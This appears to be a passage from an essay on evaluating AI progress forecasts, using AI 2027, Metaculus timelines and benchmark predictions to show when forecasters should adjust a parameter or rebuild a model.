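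The forecast could be scored because it was detailed. Eli Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. If the writers had predicted only that AI would "advance rapidly", they would have been right, but scoring the prediction would have taught them nothing.

### Different forecasts, different quantities

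Some forecasts have underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems. Forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave AI about a 9 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and skilled generalist forecasters gave it about 2 percent. AI systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

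Yet respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 made the opposite error. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. One respondent, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, made the same two mistakes, guessing too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. These forecasters would seem too optimistic about AI if scored only on benchmarks, and too pessimistic if scored only on revenue.

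Forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI later while AI was passing one difficult test after another. Their median forecast was 2031 as of December 2024, according to Benjamin Todd's 2025 review for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By late July 2026, Metaculus showed October 2032 for its "first general AI system".

Part of this shift would have happened without any bad news. Suppose AI has the same chance of reaching the standard each year, given that it hasn't yet, and the median wait is six years. After a year without success, the median wait is still six years, so the median date is a year later. The two readings were 19 months apart, and the median date moved by between 10 and 21 months, depending on when in 2031 the first date fell, so the wait hardly changed. The forecasters did not become much more pessimistic, but they also didn't take the new test results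 as a reason to shorten the wait.

The definition also matters. Metaculus requires a single system that can pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car with robot hands, among other things. Better scores in mathematics are little evidence that a system can assemble the car. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that two people may both expect machines that outperform people at every task to arrive late, one because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly and the other because they think high scores won't mean much for real work. Rapid progress on benchmarks is strong evidence against the first view and hardly any against the second.

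Forecasts can also have different conditions. The AI Futures Project's recent dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, while an unconditional Metaculus date should allow for pauses like those of 2026. Both could be accurate even if they were years apart.

### When to adjust and when to start again

If a forecaster gives well-calibrated 80 percent ranges for ten independent quantities, about two should fall outside their ranges, and five or more will do so only about 3 percent of the time. The forecaster therefore has reason to change something after five misses but not after two. If the quantities depend on one another, as AI benchmarks do, a cluster of misses is more likely and is weaker evidence of a problem.

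When the misses all point the same way, it is usually enough to change a parameter, and to change it only part of the way. Suppose a forecaster writes a scenario like *AI 2027* and finds that the first nine months ran at 65 percent of the expected pace. The forecaster had been unsure of the pace by a factor of about 1.5, and thinks that nine months of noisy data could be off by a factor of about 1.35. In logarithms, these are standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3. The usual formula for combining two uncertain estimates gives the data a weight of

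$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+0.3^2} = 0.64$$

and a revised pace of $0.65^{0.64}$, or 76 percent of the original. Using 65 percent would treat nine months of data as certain, while keeping the original pace would ignore them.

When some forecasts are too high and others too low, changing one parameter won't fix them all. Revenue grew faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and benchmark scores grew more slowly. Slowing the whole scenario down would improve the benchmark forecasts but make the revenue forecast worse, so the forecaster has to revise the assumed link between what AI can do and what customers pay for it. The energy modellers could similarly either lower solar's starting price every year or remove the minimum price that was causing the errors. Lowering the starting price would correct the latest error, but the next forecast would still show prices falling just as slowly.

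A forecaster should also replace a model when its mechanism fails, even if its totals still look right, or when a driver outside the model starts to matter. The new model must then forecast better on data that wasn't used to build it. Otherwise it may be overfitted, like Nordhaus's cost law.

It is hard to stop forecasters from explaining their misses away, because they can nearly always claim that the event almost happened, that an outside shock prevented it, or that it is merely late. These excuses are sometimes true. Tetlock and colleagues openly tested the first one by rescoring the forecasts in their study as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022. The specialists kept their advantage, so the result did not depend on how that near miss was scored.

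They also propose that people with opposing theories agree on a test in advance. Each side says what result it expects and how far it would change its mind if it were wrong. Reviewers then mark both sides on whether they honour those commitments and whether any excuse they offer leads to a new prediction that could fail. For example, a side that says its predicted result is merely late would have to give a new date.

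A forecaster who blames bad luck for a miss should also check whether good luck produced the hits. The *AI 2027* team reported that AI's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace in their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The 1.04 figure is a fair test of the model, but the published forecast should keep the 0.66 score because the graph is what readers were given.

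Forecasters should keep every old version with its date and the reason for each change, because the pattern of changes is informative. The *AI 2027* team moved its dates later during 2025. In the first months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records. We'd expect someone responding to evidence to revise in both directions. If a forecaster's probability of an event by a fixed date keeps moving the same way in small steps, other people can predict the next step, and the forecaster should already have made that change.
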